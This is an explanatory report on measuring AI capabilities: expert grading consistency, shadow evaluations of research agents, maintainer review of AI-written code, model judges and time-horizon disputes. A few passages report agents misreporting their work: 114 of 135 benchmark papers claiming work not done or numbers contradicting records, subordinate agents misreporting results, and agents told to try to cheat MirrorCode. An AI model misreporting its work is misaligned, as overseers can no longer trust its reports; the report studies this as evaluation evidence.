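METR checks whether each model had enough tokens for its tasks before publishing a horizon. But a larger token budget doesn't always help. When the leaderboard's researchers raised the models' reasoning effort, accuracy fell in most cases. Testing a model only at a large budget can therefore understate its ability too, so an evaluator who wants its best performance has to test it at several budgets.

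## What does structured evaluation by experts add?

No program can reliably decide whether a research paper deserves publication or whether a software project should accept a piece of code. Experts can, but they disagree with each other, favour certain methods, and may mark work differently when they know an AI system produced it.

Besides fixing the tasks and criteria beforehand, the organisers therefore need to have several people grade each piece of work, hide its origin as far as they can, and report how often the graders agreed. Lattner's review of the C compiler, for example, was expert but unstructured. He was one reviewer, he knew that Claude had written the code, and he chose his own criteria. Readers learned a lot about that compiler, but they couldn't compare his verdict with later reviews of other compilers.

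### How often experts agree

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how consistent its reviewing is. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, in 2014, when two separate committees reviewed about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger experiment in 2021. They chose 10% of submissions at random and gave each to two committees, which didn't know about the experiment. The results cover 882 papers.

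| | Second committee accepts | Second committee doesn't accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee doesn't accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees agreed on 679 papers, or 77%. That sounds high, but both committees turned down most papers, so they would often have agreed even if they had drawn lots. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

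κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The first committee accepted 23.4% of papers and the second 22.1%. By chance, both would accept 0.234 × 0.221, or 5.2%, and both would turn down 0.766 × 0.779, or 59.7%. The total agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.649. Kappa is (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649), or about 0.35, which is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

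The 580 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after reading the first reviews. Without those, kappa is 0.31, about the same as in 2014.

When graders select only a few papers, raw agreement can rise while kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, falls. In choosing the best NeurIPS papers for talks and special mention, the first committee picked 29 and the second picked 25, with only three in common. The committees still agreed on 95% of all papers because both passed over nearly all of them, but kappa was only 0.08. Showing that experts found an AI-written paper outstanding therefore takes more graders than showing that they found it acceptable.

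Disagreement between committees also shrinks measured gains. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it about 15% of the time, and when one accepted a paper, the other did so about 49% of the time. If last year's AI system wrote papers like those one committee rejected, and this year's system wrote papers like those it accepted, that committee's acceptance rate would rise from 0 to 100%, but the other committee's would rise by only about 34 points. An evaluator would need about 25 papers from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting even that smaller rise at the usual 95% confidence level.

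Some of the disagreement concerns borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted two verdicts as consistent if the committee had marked a paper as a close call, disagreement fell from 23% to 16%. The two committees' average scores also correlated at 0.59, so a study that publishes scores gives readers more information than one that publishes only verdicts. Averaging scores across committees helps too, since by the standard formula the mean score of two such committees would correlate at about 0.74 with the mean of another two.

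### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues looked for another way to grade AI research partly because of the randomness of conference reviewing. In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. They have spent months on the question, so they know which approaches work. Their answer isn't online, so the agent can't look it up. According to the team's essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the idea came from collaborators at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

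The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, which they call Personas and TabPFN. Personas examines whether a language model's character traits, such as formality or caution, can be separated and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. TabPFN concerns an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

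Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 in model credit and a separate budget for running experiments. It could search the web, start further agents and send drafts to AI reviewing tools. Besides granting the extension, the team fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked for a more readable rewrite. For each paper, one of the original authors then filled in a conference review form.

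| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote code to reproduce their results. Before the runs, the team had asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about error loops expected an agent to get stuck in one, but none did. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

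The agents did worse at deciding what to try and when to give up. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been asked for couldn't work. The paper's evidence came almost entirely from data the agent had artificially altered. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to this conclusion "a huge leap".

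Both agents had access to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later considered serious. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, said its agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

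Nguyen's review shows why it is useful to ask someone who has already worked on the question. He could confirm from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, while a conference reviewer would have had to rely on the agent's report. The agent was right about its individual experiments but wrong about what they proved, and a single pass or fail grade would not show that difference.

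The team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether OpenClaw had been holding the agents back. Unlike the earlier agents, this one spent its money too quickly. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the one it chose or writing the paper. It did find a real data set of the kind the task called for, but the team again saw experiments that were too small, no new contribution and a badly formatted paper. The team's own assessment is weaker evidence than a new grade from Nguyen would be.

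### How much weight can two papers bear?

Kirgis and colleagues list the small number of papers and the lack of blinding as limitations. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa remarked that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. The criticism may be fair, but a biased reviewer would also write it. Africa and Nguyen also co-authored the study, and its core team is known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without people.

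Bias is an unlikely explanation for the rejections. The AI reviewer had no paper of its own to defend and found many of the same faults. However, it never accepted anything, so it might have rejected good papers too. The page limit and the unspent money are matters of record, and the team published the reviews for anyone to check. Overall, the evidence that these two papers were poor is strong, but it is much weaker evidence about what agents can do on other questions. Because only one person graded each paper, nobody can calculate a kappa for shadow evaluations.

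Critics have focused on the scaffold. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), which reprints a Nature Portfolio article, reports that some experts thought a scaffold with stricter controls would have solved some of the problems. The team says it is still improving the scaffold and plans to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, though Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research.

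*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses a similar design on a larger scale. Scientists at US national laboratories contributed unpublished ideas for follow-up research and the conditions that any acceptable paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, mostly because they included claims of work the agent hadn't done or numbers that contradicted its records.

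The integrity failures contrast with the shadow evaluations, where the team found no significant reward hacking. Subordinate agents misreported results in five cases, but the main agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five. The two projects used different agents and different sciences, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

Because the criterion is all-or-nothing, next year's agents could improve a great deal before any meets every condition. Reporting the share of conditions met would show that progress earlier.

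### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Researchers can compare automatic and expert grading directly in software. In large open-source projects, maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. Coding benchmarks usually replace their judgement with a set of tests.

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, was an early attempt to measure the difference. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects, and its code passed all the tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff examined 15 submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready for a project to accept. They found missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. They estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a task from scratch. The result is mainly of historical interest because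 the model is now old and the staff examined only four passing submissions.

A follow-up by METR (2026) was much better structured. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and 47 written by human developers, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The AI changes came from five models, ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The projects had accepted all 47 human changes years earlier.

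The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although their projects had accepted all of them before. This is another sign of how variable expert decisions are. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

The study also compares how fast expert grades and test scores improve. In the table below, positive numbers in the last column mean test scores rose faster. The figures after ± are standard errors, and all values are in percentage points.

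| Models and projects included | Test score minus maintainers' score | Difference in yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
| All, without the adjustment | 34.9 ± 2.2 | 15.5 ± 4.6 |
| Only models that were the best at release | 20.6 ± 3.0 | 4.1 ± 12.1 |
| Only the project Sphinx | 23.3 ± 4.1 | 21.4 ± 7.6 |
| Only the project scikit-learn | 18.3 ± 4.6 | −12.1 ± 10.0 |

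The first column is similar throughout, so the tests clearly overstate how much of the code maintainers would accept. The second column changes a lot, and even changes sign, depending on the choice of models and projects, so METR calls it weak evidence that maintainers' scores improve more slowly. Several hundred expert reviews were enough to establish the gap between tests and maintainers, but not to show whether it was growing.

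The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes show progress that the acceptance rate does not. The share of acceptable changes barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many of the newer model's failures were less serious, because its code passed the tests and maintainers objected only to its quality.

Tests can also reject correct solutions, as OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. METR checked for this by showing maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue. METR also warns against treating the results as a limit on what the models can do, because each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. With better instructions or a round of feedback, the models might have fixed many of the faults.

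### Comparing AI work with professionals' work

*GDPval* (2025) applies blind expert comparison to jobs outside software and research. The tasks come from occupations such as accounting, property sales and social work, and require finished products such as a report or a spreadsheet. Professionals in the field compare a human expert's version with a model's and choose the better one or declare a tie. This is easier than giving marks out of ten, because the graders don't have to agree on what each mark means.

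The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes included its own name. A grader who disliked AI work, or was impressed by it, could therefore often have guessed which version was which.

In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying in 47.6% of comparisons, and OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly over time. In a later update, the best model reached about 74%. Because these scores include ties, a model that equals the professionals can score above 50%, the level often read as equality. If two equally good workers tie on 20% of tasks, for example, each wins or ties on 60%. Readers therefore need separate counts of wins and ties to tell when a model equals the professionals.

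Most newer models have scores only from GDPval-AA, the version graded by a language model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs it and reports the results as Elo ratings. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On Artificial Analysis's page for version 2.1, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning only about 51% of comparisons.

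Unlike the original study, these ratings compare models with each other, so a model can rise in the ranking without anyone learning how close it is to a professional. The ratings also reflect how many tokens the models use. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 had an expected win rate of over 85% against Sonnet 4.5, but it used more than four times as many tokens, which may explain part of the gain.

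### When a model does the grading

A model can grade thousands of pieces of work cheaply, and evaluators can rerun the same version next year. But its grades need the same checks as a person's. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a Gemini model to judge GDPval tasks and compared that model's verdicts with those of two other models. Each pair of judges agreed in 72% to 77% of cases.

As with NeurIPS, the meaning of that figure depends on how much agreement to expect by chance. Suppose two judges choose between two verdicts and agree on 75% of cases. Kappa is 0.5 if each judge favours the AI version half the time, but only 0.22 if each favours it 80% of the time. Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that professionals agree with them, since the models may share preferences.

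*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can affect scores. Two models each reviewed the same five AI-written papers twice and scored them out of ten. Gemini 4 Argon's scores averaged 5.4 and Muse Wonder's averaged 4.1. Each model's two reviews of the same paper differed by about half a point, so repeating the reviews with one model would not have revealed the disagreement between the two. A laboratory that switched from Muse to Gemini between evaluations would have reported a gain of 1.3 points on identical papers.

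### Staff polls and companies' own ratings

Developers also ask their own staff how much a model helps them, as in the surveys on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff know the work well, but these surveys usually have no fixed tasks or blinding, and if they are voluntary, enthusiasts may be more likely to respond. Suppose 30% of staff think a new model has transformed their work. If 60% of that group and 20% of the other staff respond, 56% of respondents will say the model has transformed their work.

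People also tend to overrate work they have a stake in. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked NeurIPS authors how likely their papers were to be accepted. The median answer was about 70%, but the conference accepted only about a quarter of submissions. Staff who built a model, or who own shares in the company that sells it, may be similarly optimistic.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. Anthropic's own models provide the ratings. This gives better coverage than a poll, since a model can rate work that people wouldn't have time to assess, but it also means that the company's models are rating work done by the company's models. To show that a rise in the index reflects a change in the work, Anthropic would need to keep the same version of the rating model throughout, or use the new version to rate the old work again.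 Outside experts could also grade a sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings, and Anthropic could publish the kappa, which measures how well the two sets of ratings agree beyond chance. Kirgis and colleagues note that an earlier Anthropic post also used a language model as a rater, in that case to judge how often Claude succeeded in open-ended coding sessions.

Changes in the mix of work can also move a company-wide figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If staff gave agents equal numbers of the two, the overall success rate would be 52%. If staff learned what agents are good at and made checks 70% of the tasks, the rate would rise to 63% with no change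 in the agents.

### The same graders for old and new models

Expert grades can measure a change in capability if the same people apply the same criteria to work from older and newer models. METR's study of maintainers comes closest to this. Its four reviewers followed the same instructions for five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing which model had written what. Code changes written by humans provided a fixed point of comparison. METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write more of the code they review. An extension of the study to current models should therefore mix some of the old code changes in with the new ones, so that any shift in standards affects the grades of both.

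Shadow evaluations are harder to repeat because their questions can't be reused once the answers are published. The Personas paper is now public, so a newer agent could read the answer online or have seen it in training. A new round needs new questions, which may be easier or harder. The same applies to First Proof, whose organisers set new mathematical problems for each round. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got "six or seven" of the ten problems in the second batch basically right. Even expert marking left some doubt about the score, and a result of eight in the next round could reflect easier problems or more generous marking.

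One solution is to give the new question to an old model too, and have the paper's authors grade both results without knowing which model produced which. They would still know that both came from AI systems, but that would no longer favour either one. If the graders were as inconsistent as the NeurIPS committees, the comparison would require 25 papers from each model and 50 careful reviews. At $3,000 per paper, the model credit would cost up to $150,000. Authors who know the question well may be more consistent, and fewer papers would then be enough, but checking this would require at least two of them to grade each paper separately.

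## Why do case reports describe months of work when benchmarks measure hours?

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Around the same time, Carlini reported that agents running this model had written a C compiler, a task Regehr thinks many programmers couldn't finish in six months. Six months is about 1,000 hours of work, more than 80 times METR's estimate.

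Measurement error explains only part of the difference. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even 66 hours is about a fifteenth of 1,000 hours.

Selective publication may explain some of the rest, since an agent with a 12-hour horizon can occasionally complete a much longer task. If its success rate falls with task length as in the earlier example (β = 0.86), it would complete about 2% of 1,000-hour tasks, and a developer who tried 50 of them could expect one success to publish. On this explanation, agents should nearly always fail at large projects chosen in advance by someone else. Several recent benchmarks consist of such projects, and agents complete many of the projects in two of them.

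### Tasks that agents can check themselves

Ryan Greenblatt proposed another explanation in early 2026, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. He starts by observing that in the successful projects, a program can check the results quickly and with few resources, and the work needs few ideas that aren't already on the internet.

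When work is easy to check, developers can train models on it with reinforcement learning, and agents can check their own results as they go. An agent writes or receives a set of tests, runs its program, fixes whatever fails and repeats. A bad decision usually just delays an agent that has tests, but an agent without them might never notice the mistake.

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on 1% of steps and manages to repair a share r of those mistakes. Each step then ruins the project with probability 0.01 × (1 − r), which gives these horizons:

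| Share of mistakes repaired | 0% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps at which half of projects succeed | 69 | 138 | 693 | 1,386 | 6,931 |

An agent's horizon is 20 times longer on projects where it can repair 95% of its mistakes than on projects where it can repair none. If it could repair all of them, it could finish a project of any length. This is why Greenblatt expects horizons to grow faster than exponentially on projects where mistakes can be repaired.

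He estimates that by March 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years, if the agent could spend roughly what a human would cost. His best guess is that this was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, though he thinks a factor well above 100 is plausible. He had previously expected a factor of four. He estimates a much shorter horizon for 90% success.

One objection is that programs can check METR's tasks too. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the suite for this, because tasks that a program can score tend to be less open-ended than real work. Greenblatt replies that it matters whether the agent can run the check itself. An evaluator may have an automatic score that the agent can't see or reproduce while it works. He thinks agents' performance drops more when they lose access to the score than it does with the further step to tasks that no program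 can score.

METR's study of maintainers gives a rough measure of that further step. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the study put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 50 minutes when tests graded its code and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. That is a factor of six, compared with Greenblatt's 20, though the models and tasks differ.

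### Greenblatt's own projects

Greenblatt built a scaffold that directs many agents and gave it two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years each. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, metrics and infrastructure, and reused some of that guidance for other tasks. During the runs he reminded the agents of their priorities, told them to continue when they stopped early, and asked them to clean up their code.

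He judged that the agents had done 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs beat or nearly beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but looked likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. The code quality was low.

Greenblatt's estimates imply that the agents did between 1% and a third of each project. Both runs would be failures on a time-horizon chart, which counts only completed tasks. To count them as successes, somebody would have to define a smaller project after seeing what the agents had produced. Greenblatt doesn't say what the projects were, so nobody else can check his estimates.

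Another of his tasks was easy to check but needed new ideas. He asked the agents to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised heavily. He thinks the agents mostly made small adjustments, and that their progress matched what a strong professional would achieve in a few days to a little over a week. This fits his view that being able to check results isn't enough when the work needs new ideas. The Erdős benchmark also fits this view, since Astra failed on most of the conjectures even though Lean can check any proof.

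### One long project or many short ones?

A reader who replied to Greenblatt's post suggested that these projects may be long only because they combine many short tasks. For example, a programmer who has never seen the project could help rebuild an existing program that comes with tests by picking a failing test, running the original to see what should happen, adding the missing behaviour and checking that nothing else has broken. Somebody else could take over after a few days.

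On this view, the relevant length is the shortest shift that would still let an unlimited supply of such newcomers finish the project. The large successes might then require a horizon of only a few days or a week, much closer to METR's figures.

Carlini's numbers fit this explanation. His agents worked on the compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions. If one person would need six months to write it, each session accounted for about half an hour of human work on average. Using the line-count estimate of nearly four years, the average is just under four hours. Both averages are well within Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, although the useful sessions must have accounted for more than the average because some sessions duplicated others.

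Greenblatt accepted much of this and agreed that the horizon could well be a few days by the new definition. But he would limit the total labour to about 100 times what the project normally needs, because an unlimited supply of workers makes the test too easy. He also pointed out that an agent with a one-week horizon by this definition could do far more than an ordinary one-week horizon suggests.

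If training on checkable tasks produced the large successes, more of that training should soon produce similar successes in other checkable work. But if the successes came mainly because the projects were easy to divide into smaller tasks, progress on projects that can't be divided may be much slower.

In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published in Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra explains why long projects may be easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on what the last one revealed, but they can usually split up a month of work. Cotra compares large software projects to a school arithmetic test with 100 questions, which is 100 tasks of 30 seconds each. She doubts that this is a complete explanation, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might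 itself take two months.

### Why a project may be more than its tasks

Before the reports of 2026, Steve Newman, one of the creators of Google Docs, argued against treating projects as collections of separate tasks in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. A programmer who finishes one part of a project also learns things that help with the others, such as a trick for testing or a reason to doubt the design. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, the project loses that knowledge.

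Newman compares two of his own projects. He and two friends built the first version of Google Docs in four months, about one person-year of work. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. His later company, Scalyr, spent ten years and about 100 person-years on a system for analysing web application logs. Its engineers had to find single changes that would prevent whole classes of faults across thousands of servers. When its largest customer left, the company spent months deciding on a new direction and years carrying it out.

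Newman concludes that the skills that were enough for the first project would not have been enough for the second. He therefore rejects the idea that an agent able to complete a one-year project could complete a project of any size by applying the same skills repeatedly.

The AI-built projects of 2026 are a weak test of that conclusion. The C compiler is much closer in size to the first version of Google Docs than to Scalyr, and the definition of C didn't change during the project. Carlini's agents did start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and they still produced a compiler that could build Linux. But late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, which is the kind of problem Newman would expect to get worse as a program grows.

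SlopCodeBench, a benchmark of how code quality declines as agents keep working on a code base, comes closer to testing his concern. It has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page, GPT-6 Astra at its highest listed effort passes 16% of checkpoints by the strictest of three measures and 69% by the most lenient. The older GPT-5.6 Sol passes 14% and 71%, so the two models score about the same, though the newer one's code is less bloated. Both models cost less than $4 per checkpoint to run, and a larger budget might have raised their scores.

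### MirrorCode

In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, agents rebuild entire command-line programs. The 25 programs include file utilities, language interpreters and biology tools. The agent can run the original program on any input, read the documentation and study example tests, but it can't see the original source code or access the internet.

To solve a task, the agent's program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. The agent can run the visible tests at any time, but on average 34% of the tests are hidden, so a program that only memorised the visible answers would fail. Epoch AI scores the finished code on a separate system that doesn't contain the original, which prevents the agent from passing off the original as its own work. Epoch also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded with the current set-up.

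The budgets are large enough for serious attempts. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines for working with evolutionary trees. Epoch believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

The estimated 2 to 17 weeks of human work is 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week, or 7 to 57 times the 12-hour time horizon of Opus 4.6, the model's predecessor. MirrorCode has a fixed set of programs and Epoch reports the failures too, so selective publication can't be the only reason for the large gap between project size and time horizon. The size of the gap remains very uncertain, because the upper estimate of the human time is more than eight times the lower one.

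Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter, *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Opus 4.7 in first place with a solve rate of 56%. The 17 programs make up 68% of the set, but that figure counts a perfect run by any model on any attempt, so it describes the best case rather than typical performance.

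Reports disagree about the largest programs. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, every model still failed on the most complex tasks, but Clark quotes the researchers as saying that Opus 4.7 had successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. The scoring rule may explain the disagreement. Epoch also calls the gotree run a success, but the best versions of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solved under the benchmark's rule. Anyone using MirrorCode to calculate a time horizon would have to decide whether to count gotree as several weeks of successful work or as a failure.

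The models had probably seen many of these programs in training, since the originals are open source. Epoch tested for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some they seemed to have memorised. Epoch thinks memorisation doesn't dominate the results but can't rule out that it helped.

MirrorCode doesn't settle why the gap exists, because its tasks are easy to check and also fairly easy to divide. Gotree has more than 40 commands. Dividing Epoch's estimate by 40 gives 2 to 17 hours per command, which is close to the horizons METR measures, although the commands share some code. But agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks Python code against a long list of rules. Ruff looks at least as divisible as gotree, so divisibility alone doesn't guarantee success.

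### The same challenge with hidden tests

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, also asked models to rebuild programs from their documentation and behaviour, but got very different results. None of the nine models fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

The programs include some enormous ones, such as the video tool FFmpeg, but the median has about 8,600 lines, roughly half as many as gotree. The agents couldn't see any of the tests. They also spent little. Opus 4.7 averaged $3.81 per program, compared with $251 for gotree. The limits of 1,000 steps and six hours probably don't explain the low spending, because the model made only 93 calls on average.

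Greenblatt noticed the same tendency to stop too early in his own runs. An agent with a visible failing test has evidence that its work is unfinished, whereas in ProgramBench it has to create its own comparisons with the original. The contrast with MirrorCode therefore gives his explanation some support, though the two benchmarks also use different programs and scaffolds.

The scoring is also strict. The median program has 770 tests, and a model's version that passed each one independently with probability 99.5% would pass all of them only 2% of the time. Yang and colleagues also report partial scores but warn that even one failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw.

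Agents did much better on *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 22 programs that agents build from published standards. The agents write in MoonBit, a new programming language with little existing code to copy, although they could still translate code they had memorized in other languages. They are given 10% of the tests and can submit repeatedly until the hidden tests pass.

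| Model | Tasks solved, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 17 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 19 |

Zhang and colleagues say that each task would take an experienced developer weeks or months. If so, Opus 4.6 completed two thirds of them even though its measured time horizon was 12 hours. But the set includes readers for simple file formats such as CSV and INI, for which even weeks seems too long. Performance also fell sharply on the harder tasks.

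### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A useful experiment would test agents on programs that are easy to check but hard to build in small steps, such as systems in which many processes run at once and depend on each other's timing. Agents should do nearly as well on these as on gotree if ease of checking matters most, but much worse if the ability to divide the work matters most. Greenblatt says such software is harder to build in small steps, so he might expect a result in between.

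Another test would put programmers in the agents' position by having them rebuild gotree in one-day shifts, with a new person each day and only the code, tests and notes to work from. By Epoch's estimate, this would take 10 to 85 shifts if handovers took no time. If the team finished in a few hundred shifts, gotree would look like a collection of short tasks. If the team made no progress after thousands, agents must have some ability that people working in short shifts lack.

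Evaluators could test Newman's argument by continuing a project long after the first working version and repeatedly changing its requirements. Each request would be small and easy to check. If agents still failed more often as the program grew, the cause would have to be the accumulated project, because the requests would be no harder than before.

### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

Cotra published a forecast on 14 January 2026 that leading models would have a 50% horizon of about 24 hours on METR's tasks by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra decided that her forecast had been much too low.

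She knew the 12-hour figure was very uncertain, so she also looked at the individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, though only four reliably. She then considered the reports of the compiler, the browser and a port of a large game, in which agents did better than their measured horizons suggested.

She now guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on the kind of task METR uses. She thought they had already passed 100 hours on very precisely specified projects like the compiler, but she treated those separately. The reports made her more confident that capabilities were rising, but she didn't use their human-time figures as measurements on METR's scale.

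A 12-hour time horizon would grow to about 130 hours in ten months at METR's 89-day doubling time, but only to about 60 hours at a doubling time of 131 days. Her forecast therefore depends on the faster rate. METR's published figures can't confirm it or rule it out, because its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fall on both sides of 100 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a figure of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of that model, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

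Greenblatt made a bolder forecast for tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. By the end of 2026, he expected a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. MirrorCode's June results were well short of this, since the best model succeeded in little more than half of the runs on a set that also included small programs. Later models and larger budgets could have closed much of that gap, but confirming a horizon of years would require projects that take a person years, and even MirrorCode's hardest programs would take months.

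His forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research in 2026 also looks too low. According to thezvi, he expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, whereas METR's report on Anthropic puts it at about 2, with a wide interval.

### Why the human-time figure needs correcting

If someone added the C compiler to METR's chart at 1,000 hours, it would appear 6.4 doublings above Opus 4.6's measured horizon, or more than two years of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Both points would represent the same model, so the apparent gain would come from comparing different kinds of task.

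Dividing by Greenblatt's factor of 20 reduces the compiler project's length to 50 hours, about four times the measured horizon. A factor of 100 reduces it to 10 hours, slightly below the horizon, so whether the report shows any gain depends on the factor. Greenblatt also used the compiler as evidence when he revised his estimate, so using his factor to adjust the compiler's length would be partly circular. Even the right factor would convert only the project's length, and one success would still not establish a 50% success rate.

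For ordinary work at AI companies, benchmark time horizons need to be adjusted down rather than up. Greenblatt thought horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. The rough figure of 2.2 hours calculated earlier from OpenAI's October data is about a fifth of the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam attributes such differences to the choice of benchmark tasks that a program can mark right or wrong.

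Comparing models on the same kind of task avoids the need to convert their work into human time. Opus 4.5 solved 10 of the SWE-AGI tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 15, a difference that is the same whether a human developer would need two weeks or two months for each task.

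## Was Claude Mythos Preview a sudden gain?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it to the public. Only selected partners received access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Sceptics replied that Anthropic was exaggerating, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many of the same tests.

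The dispute concerns general capability, the discovery of vulnerabilities (weaknesses in software) and the development of exploits (programs that take advantage of those weaknesses). The evidence for a sudden gain is good for exploit development, weaker for general capability and inconclusive for discovery.

### Five months ahead, or one?

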